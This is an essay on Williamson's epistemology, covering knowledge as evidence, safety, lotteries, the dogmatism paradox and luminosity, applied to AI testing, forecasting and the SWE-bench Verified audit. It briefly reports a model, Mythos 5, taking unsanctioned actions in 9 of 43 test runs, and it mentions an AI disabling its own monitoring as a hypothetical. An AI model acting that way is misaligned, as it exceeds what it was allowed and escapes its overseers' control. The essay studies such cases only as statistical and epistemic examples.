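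Dodd, in *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries*, argues that there is no good place to draw this line, because any version of safety that explains why Lottie can't know also leads to scepticism. In defence, Williamson sometimes refuses to define closeness independently of knowledge, according to the account of a survey by Hawthorne in 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*. We may therefore have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell which possibilities are close. This makes safety hard to refute, but less useful to someone unsure what to include in *K*. Williamson warns that anyone who used safety to settle particular cases, without thinking about knowledge itself, "would very likely get it wrong".

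### Normality instead of closeness

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) use normality to explain how people can know things they haven't observed. On their account, a person's knowledge rules out possibilities that are sufficiently less normal than what actually happens. How normal a possibility is depends on the question under discussion. The more probable an answer to that question is on the person's evidence, the more normal the possibilities in which it is true.

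Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is which flip that will be. The probability is 1/2 for the first flip, 1/4 for the second, and so on. The first seven add up to 127/128, just over 99%. With a threshold of 99%, a person can believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips, and if it lands heads on the first, they know that it will do so within seven. But when the question is which lottery ticket will win, every answer is equally probable. No ticket's win is less normal than any other's, so Lottie can't rule out that hers will win.

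The account also allows people to learn regularities. A bag contains a fair coin and a double-headed one. You take one without looking, toss it 100 times and get 100 heads. Goodman and Salow think that if anyone can know a regularity by induction, you can now know that the coin is double-headed. They can explain this, because a double-headed coin is 2^100 times as probable on your evidence as a fair coin that landed heads every time.

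The same example shows why safety has trouble explaining both lotteries and induction. You could easily have picked the fair coin, and its 100 tosses would have been like a lottery with 2^100 tickets, one for each sequence of heads and tails. If every ticket in a lottery has a close possibility of winning, then the fair coin landing heads 100 times is also a close possibility, and you can't know that your coin is double-headed. A defender of safety could say that 100 heads is a remote possibility, but would then have to explain why Lottie's ticket winning isn't.

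Goodman and Salow avoid this trouble by making knowledge depend on the question. Suppose an engineer knows that a model fails on average once in a million uses, and customers are about to use it a million times. If the question is which uses, if any, will fail, their account with a 99% threshold lets her believe that at most four will, and she knows this if none fails. She can't know of any particular use that it won't fail. If the question is whether the twelfth use will fail, she can know that it won't, provided it doesn't. Goodman and Salow leave open how a conversation determines the relevant question, which they call an urgent topic for further research. Until that is worked out, their account doesn't settle which of these propositions the engineer should put into *K*.

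Williamson couldn't simply adopt Goodman and Salow's account, because they treat evidence as only part of what a person knows. On their account, the engineer may know by induction that the twelfth use won't fail, while the probability of this on her evidence stays at 99.9999%. On E=K, which equates her evidence with what she knows, that knowledge would be part of her evidence and so have probability 1. Someone who accepts both E=K and their generous view of knowledge would therefore assign probability 1 to many things that Goodman and Salow regard as only very probable.

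Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, also appeals to normality, but to explain when a belief is justified. Roughly, evidence gives a belief *normic support* if, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the belief were false than if it were true. If Lottie's ticket wins, nothing needs explaining, since some ticket had to win, but if a careful newspaper prints the wrong number, something must have gone wrong. So a newspaper report can justify the belief that her ticket lost, while the odds alone can't, even when they make that belief more probable than the report does. In *Risky Belief*, Smith accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people can be justified in believing something improbable on their evidence, because justified beliefs can be combined into a justified conjunction.

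Smith's test is useful for AI systems even if one doubts his theory. If an email arrives from an agent that was supposed to have no connection to the outside world, there must be an explanation, such as a forgotten cable. An engineer who has checked the connections can perhaps know that the agent won't send an email. But if an agent that fails once in 10,000 uses fails today, there may be no explanation except that it sometimes fails, so someone who has seen only its failure rate is more like Lottie.

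Ordinary judgements about knowledge show a similar pattern. Turri reports in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* that people deny that a ticket holder knows her ticket will lose when they hear that 99% of all tickets lose. He found that people process information about a particular item's tendencies differently from information about a whole population.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose testers run an AI agent 10,000 times, in independent trials that match real use, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.0003, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. When no test fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A bound of one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure.

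Even a very low failure rate can make a failure likely if there are enough uses:

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure at 1 in a million | Chance of at least one failure at 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

After their 10,000 trials, the testers know that the agent didn't fail in any of them. It is less clear whether they also know that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. Goodman and Salow hold that confidence intervals can correspond to knowledge in favourable circumstances, and in one of their examples a threshold of about 95% lets a person know roughly how much heavier an apple is than an orange. But if twenty teams tested agents that each had a failure rate of exactly 3 in 10,000, about one team would see no failures and wrongly conclude that its agent's rate was lower, so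 the mistake seems easy to make. The testers have a stronger claim to know that the rate is below 14 in 10,000, because an agent with that rate would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of completing the trials without a failure.

If the testers have only the record to go on, the proposition that the next use will be safe is a lottery proposition. On the usual view of lotteries, they don't know it, so they should leave it out of *K* even if it is true, though they can still say that it is very probable. They certainly don't know that the next million uses will all be safe, because their tests are compatible with a failure rate that would produce a couple of hundred failures in a million uses.

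A 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how probable the different failure rates were before testing. Suppose it was equally probable that the agent never fails and that it fails on average once in 10,000 uses. An agent of the second kind has about a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so after a clean record the probability that the agent is of that kind is still 0.37 / (1 + 0.37), or 27%. Such an agent is practically certain to fail at least once in a million uses, so the probability of a failure in the next million uses is also about 27%.

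Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 11% to 35%. The chance of at least one unsanctioned action in ten more runs would then be 69% at the lower end and 99% at the upper end. This supports a prediction that the model would do it again in the same challenge under the same conditions, but it doesn't give anyone knowledge that it would. It also doesn't support any particular rate for ordinary use.

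The same problem arises within a single long task. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine Suzy, who makes a million deductions in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. She has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. If she happens to make none, she seems to know her conclusion, since she deduced it competently from something she knew. John knows Suzy's error rate but can't follow her reasoning. When he overhears her conclusion, he doesn't seem to know that it is true. A person who can't check an AI system's long chain of reasoning, and knows only how often the system makes mistakes, is in John's position. A computer-checked proof puts them in a better position, because their confidence then rests on the checker.

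Suppose we apply the same arithmetic to catastrophe itself, treating the last ten years as ten independent trials in which AI might have caused a catastrophe and didn't. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the annual risk was below 26%. Even this assumes that the risk was the same every year, which it probably wasn't, because AI systems have changed so much. People may have good reasons to think the risk was far lower, but those reasons have to come from something other than this record.

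### Extrapolating a trend

Arguments about p(doom) often depend on what AI will be able to do in a few years. People usually estimate this by extending a trend, and small differences in the growth rate soon produce large differences in the estimate. The length of task that AI agents can do grows about 11-fold in two years if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four months.

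In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also checked his own forecasts for LEAP's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he had not expected a score that high until around 2030.

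Todd's 32% was an estimate, so it doesn't show that he falsely believed the score would be 32%. Like Lottie, a forecaster can give a probability without believing in any particular outcome. But Lottie knew the true chance, and nobody knew the chance that AI would reach 94%. Anyone who went further than Todd and took it as settled that the score would stay below 50% believed something false, and so didn't know it.

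It is harder to say whether the people who expected faster progress knew that it would come. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to its earlier pace, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. If progress could easily have slowed down, those who expected the faster trend to continue were right but didn't know that it would. If the companies' plans and methods had already made a slowdown unlikely, someone who understood them might have known at least that progress would stay fast. We can't tell which was the case from the fact that a forecast came true.

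An accurate forecast can also come from a method that could easily have failed. In the survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents who believed outright that the FrontierMath score would be close to 40% were right, but unless they had better grounds for that forecast than for their Cybench forecast, they could easily have been just as wrong about FrontierMath. The survey also tempers Todd's conclusion, since its respondents did rather well on several questions.

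Forecasters also cannot acquire knowledge by correcting for past pessimism. Anyone who has compared the forecasts with the results can know that many forecasts from 2025 were too low, but they would be extrapolating again if they inferred that forecasts from 2026 will also be too low. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

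The claims people can know about a trend's future are usually much weaker than the ones they want to predict. In August 2025, forecasters could know that the record FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be at least as high as the record at the time, because a record can't go down. They may also have known that AI would not transform the whole economy within a few months. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

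Predictions about mathematics show how risky it is to treat an extrapolation as knowledge. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". But his estimate still allowed for a solution, and for any dangers an AI that capable might bring. Someone who had included "AI won't solve a Millennium problem this decade" in *K* would have given the solution probability zero and calculated every other probability on the assumption that it wouldn't happen.

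## Giving evidence probability one, and losing evidence

Whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 on that person's evidence. This follows from the formula. If *k* is one of the things the person knows, it is already part of *K*, so "*k* and *K*" is true in exactly the same possibilities as *K* alone:

***P*(*k* given *K*) = *P*(*k* and *K*) / *P*(*K*) = *P*(*K*) / *P*(*K*) = 1**

By the same reasoning, anything a person knows to be false has a probability of 0.

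If Carla knew that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the probability of that on her evidence would be 1, and if she knew that it won't, the probability would be 0. So if the probability on her evidence is 5%, she knows neither. The same is true of anyone for whom it is 0.08% or 99.99%. Someone who claims to *know* that AI won't kill everyone, and also says that their evidence makes extinction by AI 1% likely, is wrong about at least one of these.

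This doesn't apply to credences. A nervous walker may know that a bridge is safe and still feel only 95% confident while crossing it.

Fallibilists reject the implication for evidential probability too. They think people can know something even if their evidence leaves some probability that it is false. Goodman and Salow can say this because they count only part of what a person knows as evidence. Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew argue in *Clarity* that sentences like "I know that she's at home, but it's possible that she isn't" can be true, and sound odd only because of what people normally convey by mentioning a possibility. On E=K, such a sentence is never true if "possible" means having a probability above 0 on the speaker's evidence.

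### Probability 1 without knowledge

The converse fails, because a proposition can have a probability of 1 on someone's evidence without their knowing it. In Indira's infinite series of coin tosses, the probability that the first *n* tosses all land heads is 1/2^*n*, which falls below any positive number as *n* grows. So the probability that every toss lands heads is 0, and the probability that at least one lands tails is 1, but Indira doesn't know that any will land tails.

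Williamson argued in 2007 that the endless run of heads can't have an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads. The tosses after the first are also an infinite series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should be *x* too. Every toss lands heads only if the first does, which has probability 1/2, and all the later ones do, which has probability *x*. So *x* = *x*/2, which is possible only if *x* is 0.

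Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that the argument is mistaken because, if we allow infinitesimals, we have to give up a basic assumption about what happens when we shift along the series by one toss. If he is right, the two series can have different probabilities, and *x* need not be 0. The dispute does not affect probabilities expressed as ordinary numbers.

An evidential probability of 0 for catastrophe would not by itself show that anyone knows there won't be one. A survey answer of 0% may also be a very small probability rounded down.

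### The charge of scepticism

If knowledge requires a probability of 1, we may know very little. Dodd (2007), in *Why Williamson Should Be a Sceptic*, accepts that Williamson can allow us to know some things through experience. But Dodd argues that Williamson must say we can't know many other things, so many that we should count him as a sceptic.

Suppose, for example, that a woman parked her car an hour ago and believes it is still there. If she knows that it is, the probability on her evidence that somebody has stolen it is exactly 0, which seems too low, since thieves do occasionally steal cars. But if she doesn't know, it is hard to see how people could know much about anything out of sight or in the future.

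Williamson would reply that she can know, and that the probability is then 1, just as it is for someone who learned from white smoke that there is a new pope. He thinks people can sometimes even come to know that all the balls in an urn are red by drawing enough red ones, putting each back before the next draw.

This shows that one can accept E=K without being a sceptic, but not which conclusions people know. Williamson needs a further account, such as safety, on which the woman can know about her car but Lottie can't know about her ticket. How well he can answer Dodd's charge depends on how good that account is.

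Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, discusses a related argument. Let *E* be that light is coming through the curtains and *H* that the sun has risen. Now take the conditional "if *E*, then *H*", in the logician's sense in which it is false only if *E* is true and *H* is false. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can know the conditional without evidence, because it could turn out to be false.
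2. Learning *E* lowers the probability of the conditional.
3. Nobody can learn something from evidence that lowers its probability.
4. So nobody can know the conditional.
5. Anyone who knew *H* could deduce the conditional from it. So nobody knows *H*.

Step 2 is surprising but correct. In the figures that Williamson borrowed from Dunn, *E* has a probability of 50%, and *H* has a probability of 90% given *E*. The probability that there is light but no sunrise is therefore 50% × 10%, or 5%, and the conditional has a probability of 95%. When the person notices the light, the conditional's probability falls to 90%, because the conditional is true whenever *E* is false and learning *E* rules out those cases. Weatherson proves that the same happens with every part of a person's evidence.

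Weatherson thinks Williamson would accept that we know only what our evidence entails, but deny that this is sceptical, because our evidence includes everything we know. Weatherson finds this partly right, but thinks that counting even knowledge of the future as evidence "stretches the concept of evidence to breaking point". He would rather say either that people can know some conditionals like this without evidence, or that they shouldn't always update by conditioning. He leans towards the second, because sometimes only someone who already has the evidence can see what it supports.

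Williamson agrees with that last point. The man who recognised John's sister need not have known beforehand that a face like that would be hers. On Williamson's account, the probability of the conditional falls from 95% to 90% when the person notices the light, then rises to 1 when they come to know that the sun has risen. So Williamson has to reject step 3. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because the light supports *H*, raising its probability from 50% to 90%, and the conditional follows from *H*.

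Weatherson defends step 3 against some apparent counterexamples. Bob is looking at the only real barn in an area full of fakes, so he doesn't know that it is a barn. Aliens then vaporise the fakes, and the resulting mist slightly clouds his view. Bob now knows that it is a barn, though Weatherson says that the probability that it is one has gone down a little. Weatherson answers that the aliens removed an obstacle to Bob's knowledge but didn't teach him anything, just as someone who picks up a banana peel in the chef's path hasn't cooked the soup. On E=K, the probability would instead rise to 1 as soon as Bob knew, even though he sees less well than before. That is hard to accept if one thinks of evidential probability as a measure of how good Bob's view is.

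Weatherson also has his own explanation for why knowledge seems to require a probability of 1. He holds that people can believe and know things that are less than certain, as long as the gap between their probability and 1 doesn't affect any question they are considering. We can know that Bill, who spends all his spare cash on gambling, will never be rich. But once we ask exactly how likely Bill is to win the lottery, the gap matters, and we no longer believe outright that he won't. If Weatherson is right, a researcher might know that AI won't kill everyone while she is planning her retirement, and lose this knowledge when she has to give the probability in a survey.

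### Conditioning again from the start

Bayesians usually update by conditioning their previous probabilities on what they have learned since. Under this rule, a proposition that reaches probability 1 stays there. Conditioning can only remove possibilities, and the ones in which the proposition is false already have probability 0.

Williamson can't use this rule in every case, because people lose knowledge as well as gain it. He instead keeps the initial distribution fixed and conditions it afresh on everything the person now knows. If the person has only gained knowledge, the two methods give the same result. If the person has lost some, the possibilities that knowledge had excluded come back, and the probability of a proposition the person used to know can fall below 1.

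Suppose Nora puts one red ball and one black ball into an empty bag. She then repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. By chance, every ball is red. As long as she knows what is in the bag, the probability that it holds one ball of each colour is 1, and the probability that the next ball will be red is 50%, however many reds she has drawn.

At some point Nora may begin to doubt her memory and no longer know what she put in. Suppose that, apart from the draws, everything she still knows makes "one red, one black" a million times as probable as "two reds", and ignore any other possibility. A red draw is half as probable from a mixed bag as from a bag with two reds, so each one halves these odds. If she has lost the knowledge, the probabilities are as follows:

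| Red balls drawn in a row | Odds of one red and one black to two reds | Probability of one red and one black | Probability that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 10 | 977 to 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% | 76% |
| 30 | 1 to 1,074 | 0.09% | 99.95% |

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson's own version of the example has ten thousand red draws, enough to make almost anyone suspect a mistake.

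The formula doesn't determine when Nora loses her knowledge. If she loses it after ten draws, the probability of a mixed bag drops from 100% to 99.9%. If she loses it after twenty, the probability drops from 100% to 49%. The draws can't lower it gradually, because it stays at 100% as long as the contents of the bag are in *K*. So something other than a fall in evidential probability must explain why she loses her knowledge. For example, she might stop believing that the bag is mixed, or continuing to believe it after so many red balls might be too unreliable a habit to give her knowledge.

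### The dogmatism paradox

Before she starts drawing, Nora knows that there is a black ball in the bag. Should she then decide to ignore anything that suggests otherwise? Saul Kripke presented an argument that she should in a 1972 lecture, which he published in 2011. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, sets out its premises. Applied to Nora, they are roughly these:

1. Nora knows that there is a black ball in the bag.
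2. If there is a black ball in the bag, any evidence that there isn't one is misleading, because it supports a falsehood.
3. Nora knows that premise 2 is true.
4. So she can deduce, and thereby know, that any evidence against the black ball is misleading.
5. If someone knows that a kind of action has a certain result, and wants above all to avoid that result, they should resolve now not to act in that way.
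6. Nora knows that accepting evidence against the black ball would lead her to lose a true belief or gain a false one, and she wants above all to avoid this.
7. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against the black ball influence her.

The conclusion seems absurd. By the same argument, anyone who knows that an AI company's safety report is accurate should decide in advance to ignore every later criticism of it.

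Gilbert Harman, who introduced the puzzle in print in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. After thirty red balls, Nora no longer knows that there is a black ball in the bag, so she no longer knows that the red balls are misleading and has no right to ignore them. This fits well with Williamson's way of updating. But Kripke's argument is about what Nora should resolve beforehand, while she still knows that there is a black ball. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) points out that Harman's answer doesn't explain why she shouldn't take a pill that would stop her from ever changing her mind.

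The puzzle is especially awkward for E=K. A fallibilist can say that Nora might be wrong, and that the benefit of discovering her error could outweigh the risk of being misled. But on E=K, the probability that she is wrong is 0 while she knows, so this calculation gives her no reason to keep an open mind.

Borges replies that knowing about the black ball isn't enough for Nora to dismiss the evidence rationally. She also has to know that she knows. But as *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) observes, people do sometimes know that they know something, and then the puzzle returns. That paper instead defends the dogmatic conclusion. It argues that if Nora cares only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones, it isn't irrational for her to ignore evidence against what she knows. It compares her to a gravely ill woman who has in front of her a cup of medicine that would cure any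 disease. In one sense, the woman should drink it even if she has no idea what it is.

In that sense the conclusion may be true, but it is poor advice. Anyone who adopted a policy of ignoring evidence against what they *know* would, in practice, also ignore evidence against everything they wrongly think they know.

In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) denies step 4. Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher told the class. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she couldn't reasonably dismiss this as misleading. Simpson argues that this awareness prevents her from knowing that *all* evidence against the exam is misleading, though she still knows there is an exam. He says the same about R. E. Fraser's 2022 example, in which Celia knows that her souvenir coin is fair and resolves to stay confident of this even if it lands heads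 a million times in a row.

Simpson's answer suits fallibilists better than it suits Williamson. On E=K, if Elena knows that there is an exam, "any evidence against the exam is misleading" also has probability 1, because it follows from what she knows. She could still fail to know it, since probability 1 isn't enough for knowledge. But Williamson wants people to be able to extend their knowledge by deduction, and this deduction is very simple. Simpson says that if knowledge excluded all possibility of error, dogmatism might seem reasonable.

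Salow's solution, which doesn't rely on any probability of error, starts from the principle that if you discover something consistent with everything you reasonably believe, you can keep all of those beliefs. If that is right, you can't reasonably believe something and also think that you might come across strong evidence against it. Someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won will normally believe that the *Guardian* reports this too, so they have no reason to avoid the *Guardian*.

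Salow admits that there may be exceptions. Suppose you pick up a suitcase, judge that it weighs about 15 kg, and reasonably believe that it weighs less than 18 kg. For all you believe, it might weigh more than 17.5 kg, and if you found out that it did, you should no longer be sure that it weighs less than 18 kg. It can then seem best not to find out, since finding out would either make no difference or lead you to give up a belief that you take to be true.

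Salow says you should instead ask which choice would be better *if it makes a difference*. The choice makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. On that supposition, you don't believe that it weighs less than 18 kg, so you have no reason to think you would lose a true belief.

This is the most promising reply for Williamson, but he would have to modify it. If you *know* that the suitcase weighs less than 18 kg, the probability that it does is 1 on your present knowledge, even conditional on its weighing more than 17.5 kg. To get Salow's result, Williamson would have to assess the probability under that supposition using only what you would still know after learning that it was true.

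Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raised a different problem for Harman in 2014. Suppose Nora has drawn only three red balls. This evidence against a black ball is too weak to destroy her knowledge that there is one, so she can work out that the evidence is misleading. Yet defenders of Harman's answer generally think that she should become slightly less confident that there is a black ball. According to Lasonen-Aarnio, they must then deny that people may disregard evidence they know to be misleading, which sounds bizarre.

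On E=K, while Nora knows there is a black ball, the three red draws don't lower the probability that there is one at all. This may seem dogmatic, but the draws remain in *K*, and if a longer run later destroys her knowledge of the black ball, they count just as much as the later draws. Salow similarly suggests that weak evidence can make a belief easier to overturn later without making it less accurate now.

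### Evidence that is defeated, forgotten or false

A proposition can drop out of *K* because new evidence defeats it, as happened to Nora, or because the person forgets it. In either case, the person's earlier probability may have been correct at the time. But a falsehood that someone relied on was never in *K*, so a probability based on it was mistaken from the start, and correcting it is different from updating it.

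SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of how well AI models write code, illustrates this. A model has to change the code to fix 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and automatic tests that it can't see check each fix. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the leading models.

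OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected working fixes because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

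OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may also have flaws. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit affected some claims about the benchmark but not others:

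| Proposition | Status after the audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | Still known | It is only about the scores, which the audit didn't dispute |
| The tests were sound for at least 90% of the problems | Never known | It is false |
| The leading models hadn't seen any of the problems before | Never known | It is false |
| The rise in scores was due to better coding | Not known from the scores | Seeing answers in training could also explain it |
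| Models got better at fixing code in the months after August 2024 | Plausibly still known | OpenAI says that the benchmark was a strong signal of progress at first |

People could lose the last of these through defeat. Suppose a reader knows from the early scores that models have improved, but then reads in a headline that the benchmark is worthless and stops believing they improved. The headline is misleading, since OpenAI's criticism is mainly about recent scores, but it has still removed a truth from her *K*. She may be able to recover that truth by reading what OpenAI wrote.

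Forgetting is different because the person loses knowledge without learning anything that counts against it. A year later, someone may remember that OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited but forget how it chose them. Her *K* still contains the percentage, but not the selection method she needs to interpret it. If she concludes that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, that new belief is unsupported and doesn't belong in *K*.

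Some invented figures show how the corrections differ. Suppose that in January 2026 two analysts both knew about the rise in scores, and neither knew whether the models had seen the answers. Without the rise, their evidence made it 50% likely that coding ability had improved in those six months. The rise was 80% likely if ability had improved and 20% likely if it hadn't, allowing for the possibility that the models had seen the answers. Given the rise, the probability of an improvement was therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, and one analyst gave that figure. The other treated it as certain that the models had never seen the answers, concluded that the scores were very unlikely to have risen without an improvement, and said 95%.

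Both then read OpenAI's findings, which make a rise much more likely even if there was no improvement, say 70%. The probability of an improvement falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, for both of them. The analyst who said 80% in January was right then and now has to update, but the one who said 95% was already wrong, having assumed something that was never part of the evidence.

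## When one cannot tell what one's own evidence is

The analyst who said 95% had treated an assumption as something she knew, and she may have been sincere. Williamson thinks people can't always avoid mistakes about what they know, because they aren't always in a position to know whether they know something. If E=K, then they can't always tell what their evidence is. His main argument for this starts with the example of feeling cold.

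### The cold morning

A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues that even feeling cold isn't luminous, though it is hard to see how people could feel cold and have no way of knowing it. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2013) gives a clear version of the argument.

Freya wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Now divide the morning into milliseconds. If dawn is at six, there are more than 21 million of them, and Freya notices no change in her feelings from one to the next. The argument has four premises:

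1. At dawn, Freya feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does. (This follows if feeling cold is luminous.)
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At noon, she doesn't feel cold.

By premises 1 and 2, Freya knows at dawn that she feels cold. By premise 3, she still feels cold a millisecond later. By premise 2, she knows this too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that, and so on until noon. But by premise 4, she doesn't feel cold at noon. Premises 1 and 4 are just part of the story, so either premise 2 or premise 3 must be false. Williamson rejects premise 2 and concludes there is a time when Freya feels cold without being in a position to know it.

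He defends premise 3 by appealing to safety. Suppose Freya feels cold at one moment but not at the next. She can hardly tell the two moments apart, so at the second she is almost as confident that she feels cold, but she is wrong. Her belief at the first moment was true but too close to error to be knowledge. To know that she feels cold, she must have a margin for error: she must also feel cold in very similar situations.

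The argument works for almost any condition that people can move out of gradually. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker mentions being in pain, using two words with the same meaning, and having a certain proposition in one's evidence.

### Doubts about the margin for error

Berker objects that safety doesn't establish premise 3, because it only requires Freya to avoid false beliefs in similar situations. If she stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, so safety gives us no reason to deny that she knew she felt cold for as long as she did. One could reply by adding the premise that if she believes it at one moment, she still believes it a millisecond later. But applying that premise repeatedly would imply that she still believes it at noon, just as the premise that losing one hair never makes anyone bald would imply that nobody is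 bald.

Those who think feelings are luminous often also think that feelings are by nature something careful people have true beliefs about. Berker says Williamson can't simply assume they are wrong, because the dispute is largely about this.

Srinivasan replies that safety also depends on what could easily have happened. Even if Freya's belief ended at exactly the right moment, it could easily have lasted slightly longer, because people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles will tend to think the same of a jar of 999. In case feelings and beliefs are too closely connected for Freya's belief to outlast the feeling, Srinivasan also appeals to Freya's confidence. Just after Freya stops believing that she feels cold, she is still nearly as confident of it as before, and this misplaced confidence is enough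 to show that her earlier belief wasn't knowledge. Berker thinks a defender of luminosity can answer this too, by connecting feelings to degrees of confidence.

It isn't obvious who is right about feelings. But Williamson needs only the claim that *knowledge* isn't luminous to show that people can't always identify their evidence, and Berker's defence is much less plausible for knowledge than for feelings. Whether people know something depends partly on facts outside their minds, such as how reliable their sources were, and nothing ensures that their beliefs about these facts are true. *Anti-luminosity* accepts this conclusion but rejects the argument about Freya, and offers a separate counterexample to the claim that people who know something can always know that they know it.

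### Knowing without knowing that one knows

According to the KK principle, whoever knows something knows that they know it. There is an argument against this like the one about Freya. Ingrid is watching a boat approach with a number 7 on its sail. At first the number is a blur and she can only guess it. By the time the boat reaches the harbour, she knows it is a 7. At the first moment she knows this, her belief that she knows is too close to error to be knowledge, because a millisecond earlier the sail looked almost exactly the same and she was almost as confident that she knew the number, but she didn't know it. So at that first moment she knows that the number is 7 without knowing that she knows.

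On E=K, Ingrid's evidence then includes the proposition that the number is 7, but she can't tell that it does. People can also be unable to tell that something is *not* part of their evidence, like the zoo visitor who mistook a painted mule for a zebra and thought he knew it was one.

Williamson points out that people can be unable to tell what their evidence is even when they have made no mistake. To find out that you don't know something, you may have to search through everything you know, which takes time. Suppose somebody asks whether you know of any AI model that has disabled its own monitoring. You might think for a minute before deciding that you don't. During that minute, your evidence includes no such case, but you don't yet know that.

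If people can't always tell what their evidence is, they can't always tell how probable a hypothesis is on that evidence.

### A light with three positions

Williamson uses simple models to work out how improbable it can be, on someone's evidence, that they know something they do know. The simplest model has three possibilities, which can be illustrated by a light on the left, in the middle or on the right of a distant panel. Each position is equally likely before anyone looks. An observer can tell left from right, but she can't tell either from the middle. If the light is on the left, she knows that it isn't on the right. If it is in the middle, she can't exclude any position.

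| Where the light is | Positions she can't exclude | Probability that it isn't on the right | Probability that she *knows* it isn't on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left, middle | 1 | 1/2 |
| Middle | Left, middle, right | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Right | Middle, right | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the light is on the left. The observer knows that it isn't on the right, so this has a probability of 1 on her evidence. But she would know it only if the light were on the left, and on her evidence the light is equally likely to be in the middle. So the probability that she knows it is 1/2.

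The probability of a hypothesis on her evidence can also differ from her *expectation* of that probability, which is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each is. When the light is on the left, the probability that it isn't on the right is 1. But on her evidence, she is equally likely to be in a situation where this probability is 1 and in one where it is 2/3, so her expectation is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 2/3), or 5/6. If she averaged to allow for her uncertainty, she would get the wrong answer.

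### The unmarked clock

Williamson's more realistic example is a clock with a single hand and no marks on its face. The hand can point to any of many evenly spaced positions, and someone looking from a distance has to judge where it is pointing. Suppose there are 60 positions, numbered like minutes, and the hand is at 20. The viewer can see that it isn't at 40, but she can't tell 20 from 21.

Williamson uses *h* here for the viewer's margin for error, not for a hypothesis. It is the number of steps on each side of the true position that she can't rule out. If *h* is 5 and the hand is at 20, the most she can know is that the hand is somewhere from 15 to 25. That range contains 2*h* + 1 = 11 positions.

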